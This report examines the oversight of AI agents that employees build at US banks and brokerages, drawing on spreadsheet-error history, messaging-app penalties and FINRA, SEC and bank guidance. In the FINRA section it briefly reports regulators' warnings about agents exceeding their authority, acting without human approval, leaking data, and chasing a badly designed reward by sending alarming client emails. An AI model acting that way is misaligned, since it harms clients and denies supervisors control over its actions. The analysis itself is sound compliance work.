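There are good reasons to think that employee-built agents seldom do serious harm, which could explain the short list of cases. Many of them only answer questions, and the others often need a person's approval to act. AI incidents also attract a lot of attention, as the headlines about Binance show, so a journalist or plaintiff's lawyer who learned that an agent had lost a bank's money would have a strong reason to publicise it.

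Alternatively, harm may be more common but go unseen. The experiments in simulated companies support this, because some of the agents' errors would have been hard to notice. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, adds that an agent can create a vulnerability while pursuing its assigned goal, and that staff may struggle to spot this as it happens. Her article is an opinion piece, but the experiments show that the problem is at least realistic.

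The lack of public reports is weak evidence that serious incidents are rare. Suppose banks run 20,000 agents for a year and the public hears of no serious incident. If every serious incident became public, the expected number for the year would probably be below three, because with three or more expected, the chance of hearing of none would be less than 5%. If only one in ten became public, the expected number could be almost 30. Nobody knows the true share, and for small errors it is probably far below one in ten.

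The evidence suggests that data leaks through unapproved tools cause harm that goes unseen. Netskope's data show that many employees of financial firms use personal AI apps. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93% increase in employees trying to upload sensitive data to AI tools. That figure covers companies in general and counts attempts, some of which security software presumably blocked. Even so, Community Bank's employee is very unlikely to have been the first in US banking to upload customers' details to an unapproved app, although the bank's parent was the first company to file such a report. Most such uploads may not lead to fraud, but the customers have still lost control of their data.

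Small errors in a bank's records are probably also more common than the public cases suggest, because agents make them in experiments, reviewers miss some of them, and banks have no duty to publish them. Their cost is unknown. Many may be harmless, and employees made plenty of mistakes in the same records before they had agents.

A bank that lost hundreds of millions of dollars through an agent would struggle to hide the loss from its auditors and investors. The cause would probably come out too, as it did when spreadsheet errors contributed to JPMorgan's trading loss in 2012. No such case has been reported, which is reasonable evidence that employee-built agents have not yet caused a loss on that scale. It is weaker evidence about future losses, because banks have only recently begun to let large numbers of employees build agents.

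## What earlier employee-built tools showed

Long before AI agents existed, bank employees built their own software, mostly in spreadsheets but also as macros (small programs that run inside spreadsheets) and home-made databases. The older name for this is end-user computing. Most spreadsheets audited from 1995 to 2004 contained errors, but probably few had errors serious enough to derail a decision. Banks' remedies were sensible, but the UK's banking supervisor was still finding gaps in them in 2021. US regulators have also imposed nearly $3.6 billion in penalties because staff at financial firms used messaging apps for business without keeping the records.

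### The London Whale spreadsheet

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The press called the trader responsible the London Whale because his positions were so large. An appendix to the bank's internal task force report, published in January 2013, describes how a spreadsheet made the portfolio look safer than it was.

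The office measured its risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but the worst days. It assigned a quantitative expert in London to create a new VaR model. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes the appendix's finding that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets that staff had to fill in by copying and pasting data from one to the next. The bank's Model Review Group noticed this and said the model should be automated, but approved it anyway, and nobody automated it.

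After the losses, the group found a mistake in a formula. The modeller had intended to express each change in a rate as a share of the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead:

Intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

Actual: (new − old) / (new + old)

Dividing by the sum of the two rates instead of their average halved every calculated change. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula would give a change of 9.5%, but the actual one would give 4.8%. The task force concluded that the error had probably halved the estimate of volatility, which measures the typical size of such changes, and so lowered VaR.

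According to Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, the modeller reported to a trader, who told him by email in January 2012 to "keep the pressure on" the staff reviewing the model. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the model's flaws. They knew about the copying and pasting before anyone relied on the model, so the second line of defence failed as well as the first.

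The spreadsheet explains at most part of the loss. Traders built up the positions, and managers could have capped their size without any model. A correct VaR figure might have forced the office to stop sooner, but how much money that would have saved is guesswork. JPMorgan treated the problem as much wider than a formula. Its *Form 8-K* (2013) lists replacing the office's senior management and changing its mandate and controls, as well as improving the governance of models. It also acknowledges that regulators and others may see the facts differently. The mistake was not an amateur's, because the modeller had previously worked for a company that built analytical models.

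Kwak points out that if the error had doubled the measured risk, the office would have had to make smaller bets, and its staff would have looked for the cause. An error that halves the measured risk gives them no such reason to look. The credit analyst's agent could produce the same imbalance. If it wrongly reports that a borrower has exceeded its debt limit, she will probably check before accusing the borrower, but she has no reason to check if it wrongly reports that all is well. Even an agent that made both mistakes equally often would therefore leave the bank's records too optimistic.

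### How often spreadsheets are wrong

The London Whale spreadsheet attracted attention because of the loss. Field audits, in which outsiders check spreadsheets that organisations use, are a better guide to how common errors are. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) collected seven such audits, covering 367 spreadsheets. They found errors in 24% of all the spreadsheets, but in 91% of the 54 audited from 1997 onwards. Panko, an information systems researcher at the University of Hawaii, attributes the lower early figures largely to weaker methods.

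The definition of an error also varied. Two of the seven audits covered only one or two spreadsheets each. The other five were by Davies and Ikin, by Butler (twice), and by the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin, 1987 | 19 | 21% | "Serious errors" |
| Butler, 1992 | 273 | 11% | Errors large enough to require extra tax |
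| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | Spreadsheets off by at least 5% |
| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | 91% | "Major errors" |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | Errors large enough to require extra tax |

*Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) gives Panko's updated figures as errors in 94% of 88 spreadsheets and, for the 43 with enough detail, in 5.2% of cells on average. Both can be true because small error rates add up across cells, as they do across an agent's successive steps. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the chance of at least one error as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of distinct formulas in a spreadsheet and p is the proportion that are wrong. For 50 formulas, that is 93% at an error rate of 5.2% and 17% at 0.38%, the lowest rate from a field audit. The paper also warns that the audits may be biased in either direction, since auditors may pick spreadsheets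 that they suspect, or important ones that people have already checked.

Most of these errors probably did little damage. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two heads of spreadsheet auditing practices independently gave Panko data suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". That figure comes from two people's experience, not a systematic count, but it helps explain how banks could run on spreadsheets for decades without constant disaster. Future audits of employee-built agents could be misread if they don't separate minor errors from serious ones, since 94% of a set of tools could contain an error while only 5% contain a show stopper.

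In experiments that Panko reviewed, people who inspected a spreadsheet alone, cell by cell, caught only about half of the errors, even if they were experienced. Builders were also overconfident. In one experiment, the typical builder estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of the builders had made one.

The agent experiments did not compare novice and expert builders. The closest substitute is a spreadsheet experiment that Panko also describes. He and a colleague gave the same task to undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. Error rates did not differ significantly, but the experienced group had only 17 members. Of their spreadsheets, 24% contained errors, compared with 35% in the other two groups, so experience may help somewhat. The experiment did not include professional programmers.

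Spreadsheet errors that nobody catches can lead to public failures. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classified 121 reported cases from 1995 to 2026, of which 71 came from wrong formulas, mistyped data or mistakes in moving data. In 1995 an accountant for Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign, which turned a $1.3 billion loss into a gain. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund announced a loss of about $92 million that it traced to one wrong date. Another 32 cases did not depend on a wrong number, and often involved someone sharing a file without realising that it still contained hidden personal data.

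The archive consists mostly of severe cases that reached the press, so it can't show how often spreadsheets fail. It is more useful for understanding what makes a failure serious. Thorne and Collins found that the harm depended on what decision the spreadsheet was used to make, and that some very simple ones were used to set tax rates or decide which doctors a hospital could hire.

### How banks tried to control them

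By the mid-2000s, companies clearly depended on spreadsheets that few people were checking. *The Importance and Criticality of Spreadsheets in the City of London* (2007) drew on 23 interviews in London's financial district. Two interviewees volunteered that a recent spreadsheet error had led to trouble involving "many tens of millions of pounds". In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had required listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, much of which involved spreadsheets.

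Suppose the credit analyst had done her covenant checks in a spreadsheet before she built an agent. Under the controls that specialists came to recommend, she would first enter the spreadsheet in a register. *The PRA & Regulatory Reporting*, a page by Mitratech, which sells software for such controls, describes a register that holds each spreadsheet's structure, purpose, owner and history of changes. The bank would then rate the spreadsheet by the damage an error could do, so one that determines whether a borrower has breached a covenant would rank well above a list of phone numbers.

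The analyst would be the named owner and would have to hand the spreadsheet over if she changed jobs. Under change control, a second person would have to approve any new formula in a highly rated sheet, and the bank would keep the old version. If the sheet became critical, the technology department would replace it with a proper system. JPMorgan's reviewers wanted something similar when they said the VaR model should be automated.

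These controls overlap with model risk management, in which banks list, test and independently check the quantitative models they rely on. But many spreadsheets fall outside it, and US guidance from 2026 excludes simple spreadsheets from its definition of a model.

There is little direct evidence on whether the controls reduced errors, and the best comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The PRA wrote to chief executives in 2019 about the accuracy of the returns that banks send to regulators. It wrote again in September 2021, and the Bank of England's *Thematic findings on the reliability of regulatory returns* still lists insufficient controls over end-user computing and a lack of reconciliation checks, which compare a result with an independent source. Poor documentation had left staff unsure what the controls were, which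 led to errors. *Enhanced regulatory reporting*, from the banking trade body UK Finance, also describes spreadsheets that staff built outside the technology department without adequate change control. These findings show that some banks still had not applied long-familiar controls, even to figures meant for their regulator. Regulators tend to report failures, however, so their findings can't show how many errors the controls prevented elsewhere.

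Simmons & Simmons' *PRA focuses on regulatory reporting with 2 Final Notices in 3 days* (2021) describes two fines for inaccurate reporting, issued within three days in December 2021. The larger was £46.55 million, for Standard Chartered. American Banker's *StanChart hit with $61 million fine after spreadsheet error* attributes the bank's breach of its dollar funding threshold to a mistake in a single spreadsheet cell.

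The PRA's *Final Notice* (2021) gives a different cause. Staff noticed a positive number in a spreadsheet cell where they expected zero or a negative one. The bank investigated and concluded that its reporting system had counted clients' collateral but not the bank's duty to return it. This overstated the bank's dollar liquidity by $7.9 billion. The PRA also penalised the bank for taking four months to report the problem. Staff spotted the error in a spreadsheet, so the case is poor evidence against spreadsheets. If anything, it suggests that moving a tool into a central system doesn't make it correct.

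Thorne and Collins count 42 failures in 2020–26, up from 27 in 2015–19 and more than in any earlier period. They added 28 recent cases to the archive in a separate exercise, so the increase does not prove that controls are failing. They argue that the remedies are cheap and well known, but that organisations still treat spreadsheets as trivial office documents. The remedies are probably also underused because a register depends on staff to declare their own tools, which brings them extra work and no obvious benefit.

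### Messaging apps and missing records

Messaging apps on employees' phones are a closer parallel to shadow agents than spreadsheets are, because banks allowed spreadsheets. In December 2021 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, began penalising firms whose staff discussed business over channels the firms did not record. JPMorgan paid $200 million in the first case. In September 2022 the SEC imposed $1.1 billion in penalties on 16 firms and the CFTC $710 million on 11 institutions, which brought the total to $2.01 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *16 firms must pay 2b over text message violations* (2022). The trade publication Compliance Week puts the two agencies' running total at nearly $3.6 billion.

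The SEC's 2022 cases were based on US securities law that requires brokerages to preserve communications about their business. The firms admitted that they had broken these recordkeeping rules. They had failed to keep most of the messages that staff sent through unapproved channels. Compliance Week's *Compliance deficiencies highlighted in $1.8B crackdown on messaging apps* explains that the regulators also cited supervision requirements. Because a missing record was itself a violation, the regulators did not need to show that any message had cheated a client.

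Written policies evidently had little effect. Reed Smith's *Regulatory whiplash* reports that staff at several levels of authority used iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal on their own devices. They included senior managers who were supposed to enforce the rules, according to Compliance Week's *Latest off-channel comms sweep nets SEC, CFTC $477M in fines*. Carlton Fields' *Regulators Hit Jackpot* notes that regulators' warnings before 2021 were also ineffective. A manager who messages clients on WhatsApp is in a weak position to stop her team from doing so, and the same would be true of a manager who uses an unapproved agent to write her own reports.

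Firms that reported themselves, retrained staff and began to capture the messages paid much lower penalties, some only 10% as much as comparable firms (Alston & Bird, 2024). This gave firms a strong reason to search for violations. An amnesty might similarly encourage employees to declare their shadow agents.

Employees' use of WhatsApp is an imperfect parallel for shadow agents. The $3.6 billion in penalties also reflects the size of the firms and the regulators' priorities, so it doesn't show how many employees broke the rules or whether they have stopped. Staff may also have used WhatsApp because their clients did, a pressure that does not apply to agents. But shadow agents could be harder to find, because an analyst who consults one on her own phone may leave no trace with anyone at the bank or its clients, whereas a message leaves a copy with its recipient. Current recordkeeping rules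 determine which prompts and agent replies brokerages must keep.

### How far the comparison holds for agents

Agents and spreadsheets both depend on knowledge that only their users have. In 2026 the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, was about 37 metres too short. Thorne and Collins explain that the spreadsheet of starting positions needed a correction that experienced staff used to make informally, and those staff had left. The credit analyst's unwritten knowledge of a borrower's seasonal overdraft could be lost in the same way. But an agent's instructions are in ordinary English, so a successor can read "ignore the overdraft in November" more easily than she can decipher a formula that leaves out one cell.

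A spreadsheet keeps producing numbers, including wrong ones, after the employee who built it leaves. An error in a design spreadsheet for an Edinburgh children's hospital went unnoticed for eight years and led to £16 million of remedial work. A scheduled agent that uses its builder's login would presumably stop when the bank closed that account, which would be inconvenient, but someone would notice. An agent on a shared account could keep running for years after its builder left.

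The most obvious difference is that an agent can act on other systems, while a spreadsheet usually produces a number that a person then uses. This difference is partly one of degree. In 2003 a copy-and-paste mistake in a spreadsheet misaligned the Canadian power company TransAlta's binding bids for electricity contracts, which cost the company $24 million. Spreadsheets have also long had macros that can send emails or update databases. Agents let people who could never have written a macro make such connections, and an agent chooses some of its actions while running.

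The change in how banks can check these tools may matter more. A spreadsheet gives the same answer for the same inputs, so a careful review stays valid until someone edits the file. An agent's results vary from run to run, as the banking experiment showed, so one review is not enough.

Change control is also designed for changes made by someone at the bank. When a supplier updates the language model, the analyst's agent may behave differently although she has not touched it, and a register of her edits would not record the update. Excel caused a similar problem by automatically turning gene names such as SEPT1 into dates, which corrupted data in published research for years. In 2020 the body that names human genes renamed some of them to avoid this. Geneticists could work around the fault because it stayed the same, but a bank whose supplier keeps updating the model would need to treat each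 update as a change and rerun saved tests on its highest-risk agents.

Staff now also use AI to build spreadsheets, so the two kinds of tool are starting to merge. Thorne and Collins expect this to reduce typing slips but to repeat some errors consistently, because a mistake in an AI-generated formula may recur everywhere people reuse it.

Agents could clearly improve recordkeeping. Kwak complains that a spreadsheet has no audit trail, so someone can type over a number without knowing it. Thorne and Collins cite a description of end-user computing as the "dark matter" of corporate IT, because there is so much of it and IT departments see so little of it. An agent platform such as BNY's Eliza keeps records automatically. The bank would still have to ask each agent's owner what it is for, because a log can show that the agent read a borrower's accounts but not that a loan decision depended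 on its answer.

These records cover only the agents on the platform. If a bank's platform is so restrictive that staff use their own phones instead, the bank may have thorough logs of its least risky agents and no records of the others. Brokerages had a similar gap when they kept their emails while business moved to WhatsApp.

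## What regulators require of US brokerages

A US brokerage has to supervise its brokers, keep its messages to clients fair and balanced, and preserve those messages. These duties predate AI agents but also apply when brokers use them. FINRA has published increasingly specific advice on generative AI since 2024, but the advice adds no new duties. The rules are fairly definite for a single agent that emails clients, but nobody has defined how much supervision is enough for thousands of agents.

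### Rules and advice

FINRA and the SEC can fine a brokerage or bar people from the industry for breaking their rules. Much of what they have published about AI is advice, which carries no penalty of its own. Ruppert's January 2026 post on agents, for example, ends with a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) includes a similar notice that it represents the views of staff and has "no legal force or effect".

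The difference between a rule and a suggestion is less clear in practice. FINRA's 2026 oversight report only lists steps that firms "may want to consider", but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) takes the list to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adapted quality control. Law firms have a reason to advise caution, but this reading is sensible. A brokerage that skipped the suggested steps would not have broken a rule. If its agent then misled clients, though, it would have to persuade an examiner that its supervision had been reasonable without them.

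### The duty to supervise

The main binding rule is FINRA Rule 3110. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires every brokerage to supervise its associated persons, roughly the people who work in its securities business. The firm's supervisory system must be "reasonably designed" to keep them within securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must have written procedures and a registered principal, a manager who has qualified to supervise brokers, for each type of business that requires one. The procedures must also cover the supervisors themselves, according to FINRA's *Supervision*.

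A firm with a reasonably designed system has not necessarily broken the rule when one broker gets round its checks. Having no checks does break the rule, even if no client has lost money. What is reasonable for a firm depends partly on its size. FINRA oversees about 3,184 brokerages with more than 639,000 registered representatives, according to SEC figures reported in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). That is an average of about 200 per firm, but some firms have a handful and others have thousands. An owner with four brokers could read every email they send, but a firm with 10,000 needs software and sampling.

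Rule 3110 applies to people, and software cannot be an associated person, so the rule covers an agent through the person who uses it. The firm must supervise what the broker does with the agent, and neither can shift the blame to the program. Final responsibility rests with the firm, but FINRA can also take action against an individual supervisor who did not reasonably carry out assigned duties. FINRA treats a chief compliance officer as an adviser rather than a supervisor, so compliance staff who approve an agent platform do not normally become responsible for each broker's emails. They become responsible if the firm has given them that job, even by implication.

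### A broker's email agent

Suppose a broker at a retail brokerage builds an agent that reads her clients' emails and account records and drafts replies. For three months she edits every draft and sends it herself. The drafts are good, so she lets the agent send them without human approval.

The firm's duty to supervise applies as soon as the broker connects client records to the agent, even before it writes anything, because she is already using those records in the firm's business. FINRA advises firms to work out how they will comply before they test a tool. Regulation S-P, the SEC's rule on protecting customer information, also applies once the records are connected. The SEC added requirements for incident response and breach notices, with compliance dates in December 2025 and June 2026, as Hunter explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026). If the agent later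 emailed one client's statement to another, the firm would have to assess the incident and might have to notify the first client.

The rules on communications with the public apply once a message goes to a client, but not to a draft that the broker deletes. Under FINRA Rule 2210, the message must be fair and balanced and must not mislead. Under FINRA's published answers on advertising, updated in May 2024, a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. If a reply sent to a retail customer recommends an investment, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest also applies, and the firm must put the customer's interests ahead of its own.

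The number of recipients determines who has to check a message, and when. A written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days counts as correspondence. The firm must have procedures for reviewing correspondence, but it can generally check a sample after the messages are sent. A message to more than 25 is a retail communication, and a principal usually has to approve it before anyone sends it. An agent that answers the same question about a falling fund from 26 clients within 30 days could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. The 26 emails would probably count as one communication if only the client's name changed, and probably not if the agent composed each reply separately, but much of what an agent writes falls somewhere in between.

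Letting the agent send emails without the broker's approval does not trigger a new rule, but it makes the existing ones harder to satisfy. The broker's reading of each draft never counted as the firm's supervision, which is her principal's job. But it was a check on every message, and the principal could take it into account when deciding how many emails to sample. Suppose the agent sends 40 emails a day, 1% of them misleading, and the principal reads a random 5%. On average he would read one misleading email every 50 working days, and about 20 would have gone to clients in that time. This assumes that he recognises a misleading email when he reads it, which the experiments on human checking give reason to doubt.

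| Step | What applies | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The broker connects client records | Supervision, protection of customer information | The firm, and the principal who supervises her |
| She edits a draft and sends it | Fair content, review of correspondence, recordkeeping | The broker for the content, the principal for the review, the firm for the records |
| One message goes to more than 25 retail clients in 30 days | Approval in advance, in most cases | The principal, and the firm if its system did not detect the threshold |
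| The agent sends emails without approval | All of the above | The same people, and the firm must justify letting a builder turn off the check |

If the broker never tells the firm about the agent, her principal cannot review its settings. That alone doesn't prove that the firm broke Rule 3110, because one employee can evade a reasonable supervisory system. But a firm that never looked for such agents, or ignored signs of them, would have a weak defence.

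### Which records the firm must keep

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires a brokerage to keep the communications it sends and receives that relate to its "business as such". The retention period is three years for brokerages and five for investment advisers, according to SIFMA (2025), the trade association for US securities firms. A brokerage must therefore keep clients' emails and its replies from the first day, whether a broker or an AI agent sends the replies. It must also keep any approvals of those messages.

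The broker's prompts and the agent's unused drafts are harder to classify, because a prompt to a program may not be a communication with anyone, and an unused draft has not been sent. If the broker forwards a draft to a colleague to discuss a client's portfolio, however, it becomes an internal communication about the business, which the rule covers. Where she writes a prompt may also matter, because one posted in a team chat that includes the agent is also a message to her colleagues.

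FINRA suggests that monitoring may include keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which version of the model was used. This goes beyond what the SEC's rule clearly requires, but it makes sense for an agent that sends its own emails. Without such logs, if a client complained about an email, the firm would have the email but no way to establish which records the agent had read or what the broker had told it to do.

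An agent that sends emails from a personal account is worse, because the firm does not even have the emails. Failing to keep them would itself be a violation, as it was in the cases that led to the messaging penalties.

### How FINRA's advice on agents developed

FINRA's Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, reminded brokerages that their existing obligations apply when they use generative AI and large language models. Ruppert cites it to show that FINRA intends its rules to be technology neutral and encourages firms to discuss their plans with the regulator. The notice covers supervision in general terms but does not set a standard for agents.

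FINRA first discussed the risks of agents in its 2026 oversight report, published on December 9, 2025, according to the law firm Debevoise in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned of agents that exceed their authority, act without human approval, disclose sensitive data, or lack the knowledge that a specialised task needs. It also warned that a long series of steps can make an outcome difficult to trace, and that the reward, the measure of success that an agent learns to pursue, can be badly designed. If someone trained the broker's agent to get as many replies from clients as possible, for instance, it could write alarming emails.

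FINRA then gave four matters for firms to consider:

- how to monitor which systems an agent can reach and how it handles data
- where a person should be involved
- how to track the agent's actions and decisions
- how to limit what it can do

These are questions rather than standards. A brokerage could answer the second one by having a person approve every email or only those that recommend an investment, and FINRA did not say which it would accept. It also did not distinguish agents that brokers build from those that engineers build. It did suggest that business and technology experts formally review generative AI projects, which is hard to reconcile with a broker making an agent alone in an afternoon. Debevoise's advice is closer to that situation, since it recommends that firms train staff and give them approved tools to reduce unsupervised use of AI.

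InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) dates the January 2026 post to January 27. The post mainly describes what brokerages had told FINRA's staff. Most importantly for supervision, Ruppert concedes that agents, unlike human employees, lack tacit knowledge, and that they may also lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A principal who has worked with a broker for years knows which of the broker's clients and habits to watch, but has much less idea when the broker's agent is likely to go wrong.

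FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7, 2026, and it gives more concrete advice. As Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, the suggested practices include:

- narrow access to the firm's systems
- no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts
- detailed logs of activity
- clear authority to shut an agent down

A year earlier FINRA had asked how firms would limit and track agents, and it now suggests some answers. The report warns that agents can compound their own hallucinated errors, and that the risks of letting them act with little human validation can be worse when their actions are hard to audit. The warning applies to agents "regardless of their specific use case", so it covers those that brokers build for themselves as well as those that the firm buys.

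The email agent could pass some of these tests and fail others. It doesn't need to trade, make payments or change accounts. But if it uses the broker's login, it may be able to reach systems that can, because a representative's login to a clearing firm's platform opens every account she handles. Criminals already steal such logins to trade in customers' accounts, according to Almazora. A separate login that could only read the necessary records and send email would be much safer, though a misleading email from the agent could still lead a client to place a harmful trade.

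The authority to shut down an agent matters most when its builder is away. If an agent starts sending wrong tax information while the broker who built it is on holiday, someone else must be able to find it, have permission to stop it, and know that stopping it is their job. A firm could test this by picking an agent at random, asking a supervisor to switch it off, and timing how long it takes.

### The SEC's priorities and "super intelligence"

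The SEC also examines brokerages and publishes a list of its examiners' priorities each year. The list for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, includes both the supervision of brokerages and "super intelligence and other advanced technologies" (SEC, 2026).

An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, as Hunter explains, and the SEC uses the new term throughout its priorities. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than people, but here it covers any AI, including an agent that drafts emails. A compliance officer who searches the SEC's documents only for "artificial intelligence" could miss the relevant passages.

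President Trump said in late November that the SEC was planning to make the term mandatory, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of 'Super Intelligence' Term* (2026). A new name would not change any of the duties described above, but firms might have to rewrite their policies and disclosures. The SEC had also scheduled a roundtable for November 9 on how market participants use SI, its risks and costs, and how the SEC could support its use (Alois, *SEC And AI*, 2026).

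Employee-built agents do not appear to be the SEC's main worry about AI. Hunter cites the law firm Morrison Foerster, which observed that the previous year's priorities emphasised firms' claims about their use of AI, while the new ones put more emphasis on protection against AI-enabled attacks, such as a fake voicemail from a chief executive. But the list of priorities is not exhaustive, and an examiner reviewing supervision or the protection of customer data could easily come across an AI agent built by a broker.

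The examiners plan to use AI tools themselves. Hunter quotes the law firm Proskauer as saying that examiners with these tools "may simply find more". A principal who reads 5% of an email agent's messages may soon face an examiner whose software has checked all of them, and who can point to every misleading email the sample missed.

### Enforcement

Examiners can refer their findings to the SEC's enforcement division. One of the division's cases closely resembles the problem of employee-built agents, although it involved neither a brokerage nor generative AI. In January 2025 the investment adviser Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million to settle charges over weaknesses in its controls on its computer models for investing. The charges included failing to supervise an employee who made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. The firm had known about the weaknesses for years before it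 fixed them.

The SEC's better-known AI cases are about marketing. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. These cases give a brokerage little guidance on how closely to watch an agent, because they were not about supervision.

The SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). WilmerHale warns that the decline does not mean lower risk, because the SEC's leaders regard the year as a starting point and want staff to open more cases that fit their priorities. The warning is unsurprising from a law firm that defends companies against the SEC. Still, brokerages keep their records for years, so a more active enforcement division could later examine the emails that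 agents are sending now.

### Whether existing rules are clear enough

FINRA holds that existing duties already cover agents. One advantage is that the 25-recipient threshold applies to letters, emails and agents' messages alike, so FINRA did not have to amend it for each. A detailed rule on agents written in 2024 would probably already be out of date. Flexible rules also let small firms do something simpler than large ones, and they prevent brokers from escaping their obligations by handing tasks to software.

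Critics can still object that a firm cannot know in advance what counts as reasonable supervision of thousands of agents. FINRA's own advice partly supports them. If agents are less predictable than traditional supervision assumes, applying the same rule to them gives a principal no guidance on what to do differently. FINRA also writes that agents may need supervisory processes specific to each one's type and scope. A brokerage can create such processes for five agents that its technology department runs, but it is unclear how it should do so for 5,000 that brokers have set up in different ways.

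The cost depends on what the firm has to review. If supervisors spent half an hour each quarter checking the settings of each of 5,000 agents, the work would take 10,000 hours a year, or five or six full-time employees, which a large brokerage can afford. Reviewing what the agents write costs far more. If all 5,000 were email agents that each sent 40 messages a day, a 5% sample would be 10,000 messages a day. At a minute per message, the firm would need about 20 full-time reviewers. Even then, if 1% of the emails were misleading, the sample would include a misleading email from any given agent only about once every ten weeks.

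Many firms would presumably use AI to review the messages instead. FINRA allows for this but suggests that firms relying on generative AI for supervision consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. A reviewing model could read every email rather than just a sample. But if the same model wrote the emails, it might well overlook its own mistakes, so the firm would need to test it on emails with known errors.

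Firms have caused some of the uncertainty themselves. Few have adopted clear policies on human oversight of AI, according to Shaw in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (2026), although they are free to write such policies before FINRA defines what is reasonable.

The dispute over recordkeeping is further along and could be a model for rules on agents. SIFMA argued in October 2025 that the SEC's rules now cover almost every kind of electronic message and impose needless costs. It wants a safe harbour for firms with reasonable policies, instead of strict liability for each missing message, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. SIFMA represents the firms that paid the messaging penalties, so its members would benefit directly. But the complaint is fair, since even a careful firm cannot capture every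 message on its employees' phones.

According to Gibson Dunn, SIFMA would also require brokerages to keep only written messages that deal substantively with the securities business and are exchanged with customers or among registered staff. The email agent's replies to clients would still have to be kept if the broker counts as a party to them. Her prompts probably would not, because the agent is neither a customer nor a registered person. The change would settle the status of prompts, but it would also remove any duty to keep the instructions that explain a misleading email. The SEC had two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October 2026, one meant to clarify or remove the "business as such" test (ThinkAdvisor, *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?*, 2026).

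A similar safe harbour for agents could protect a brokerage that kept an inventory, blocked access to trading and payments, logged every action and required approval for emails that recommend investments. Firms would then know what to build, and FINRA would not need to inspect each agent. But many firms would do only what the safe harbour required, even if their agents began failing in new ways. FINRA could reduce that risk by limiting the safe harbour to agents that only answer questions or draft text. Firms would then have to justify their supervision of any agent that sends messages by itself.

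## What regulators expect of US banks

The federal agencies that supervise US banks have published two main documents that bear on AI agents, and neither is binding on banks. In April 2026 the agencies issued new guidance on models that left out agents. In November one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of agents. Brokerages have a binding rule on supervising their brokers, whereas banks have a more general duty to operate safely and obey the law. Banks largely have to work out for themselves how that duty applies to an agent built by an employee such as a credit analyst.

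Three federal agencies supervise banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which hold a federal charter. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks, and state regulators also examine the banks they charter. Examiners read a bank's internal documents, question its staff and tell its management what to fix.

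### The April 2026 guidance on models

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies issued new guidance on model risk management for US banks. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. It replaces a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on the models that banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a handbook booklet on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of its efforts to "reduce unnecessary burden".

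The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as the sums in many spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

Whether a tool is a model depends on the calculation it performs, not the program it runs in. A covenant spreadsheet that divides each borrower's debt by its yearly earnings would not be a model. JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheets presumably would be, because they applied statistical theory to estimate possible losses.

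The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may also need it if it has unusually many or complex models, or if it does business outside traditional community banking. Community Bank, which had the breach through an unapproved AI app, belongs to a company about one-twentieth that size.

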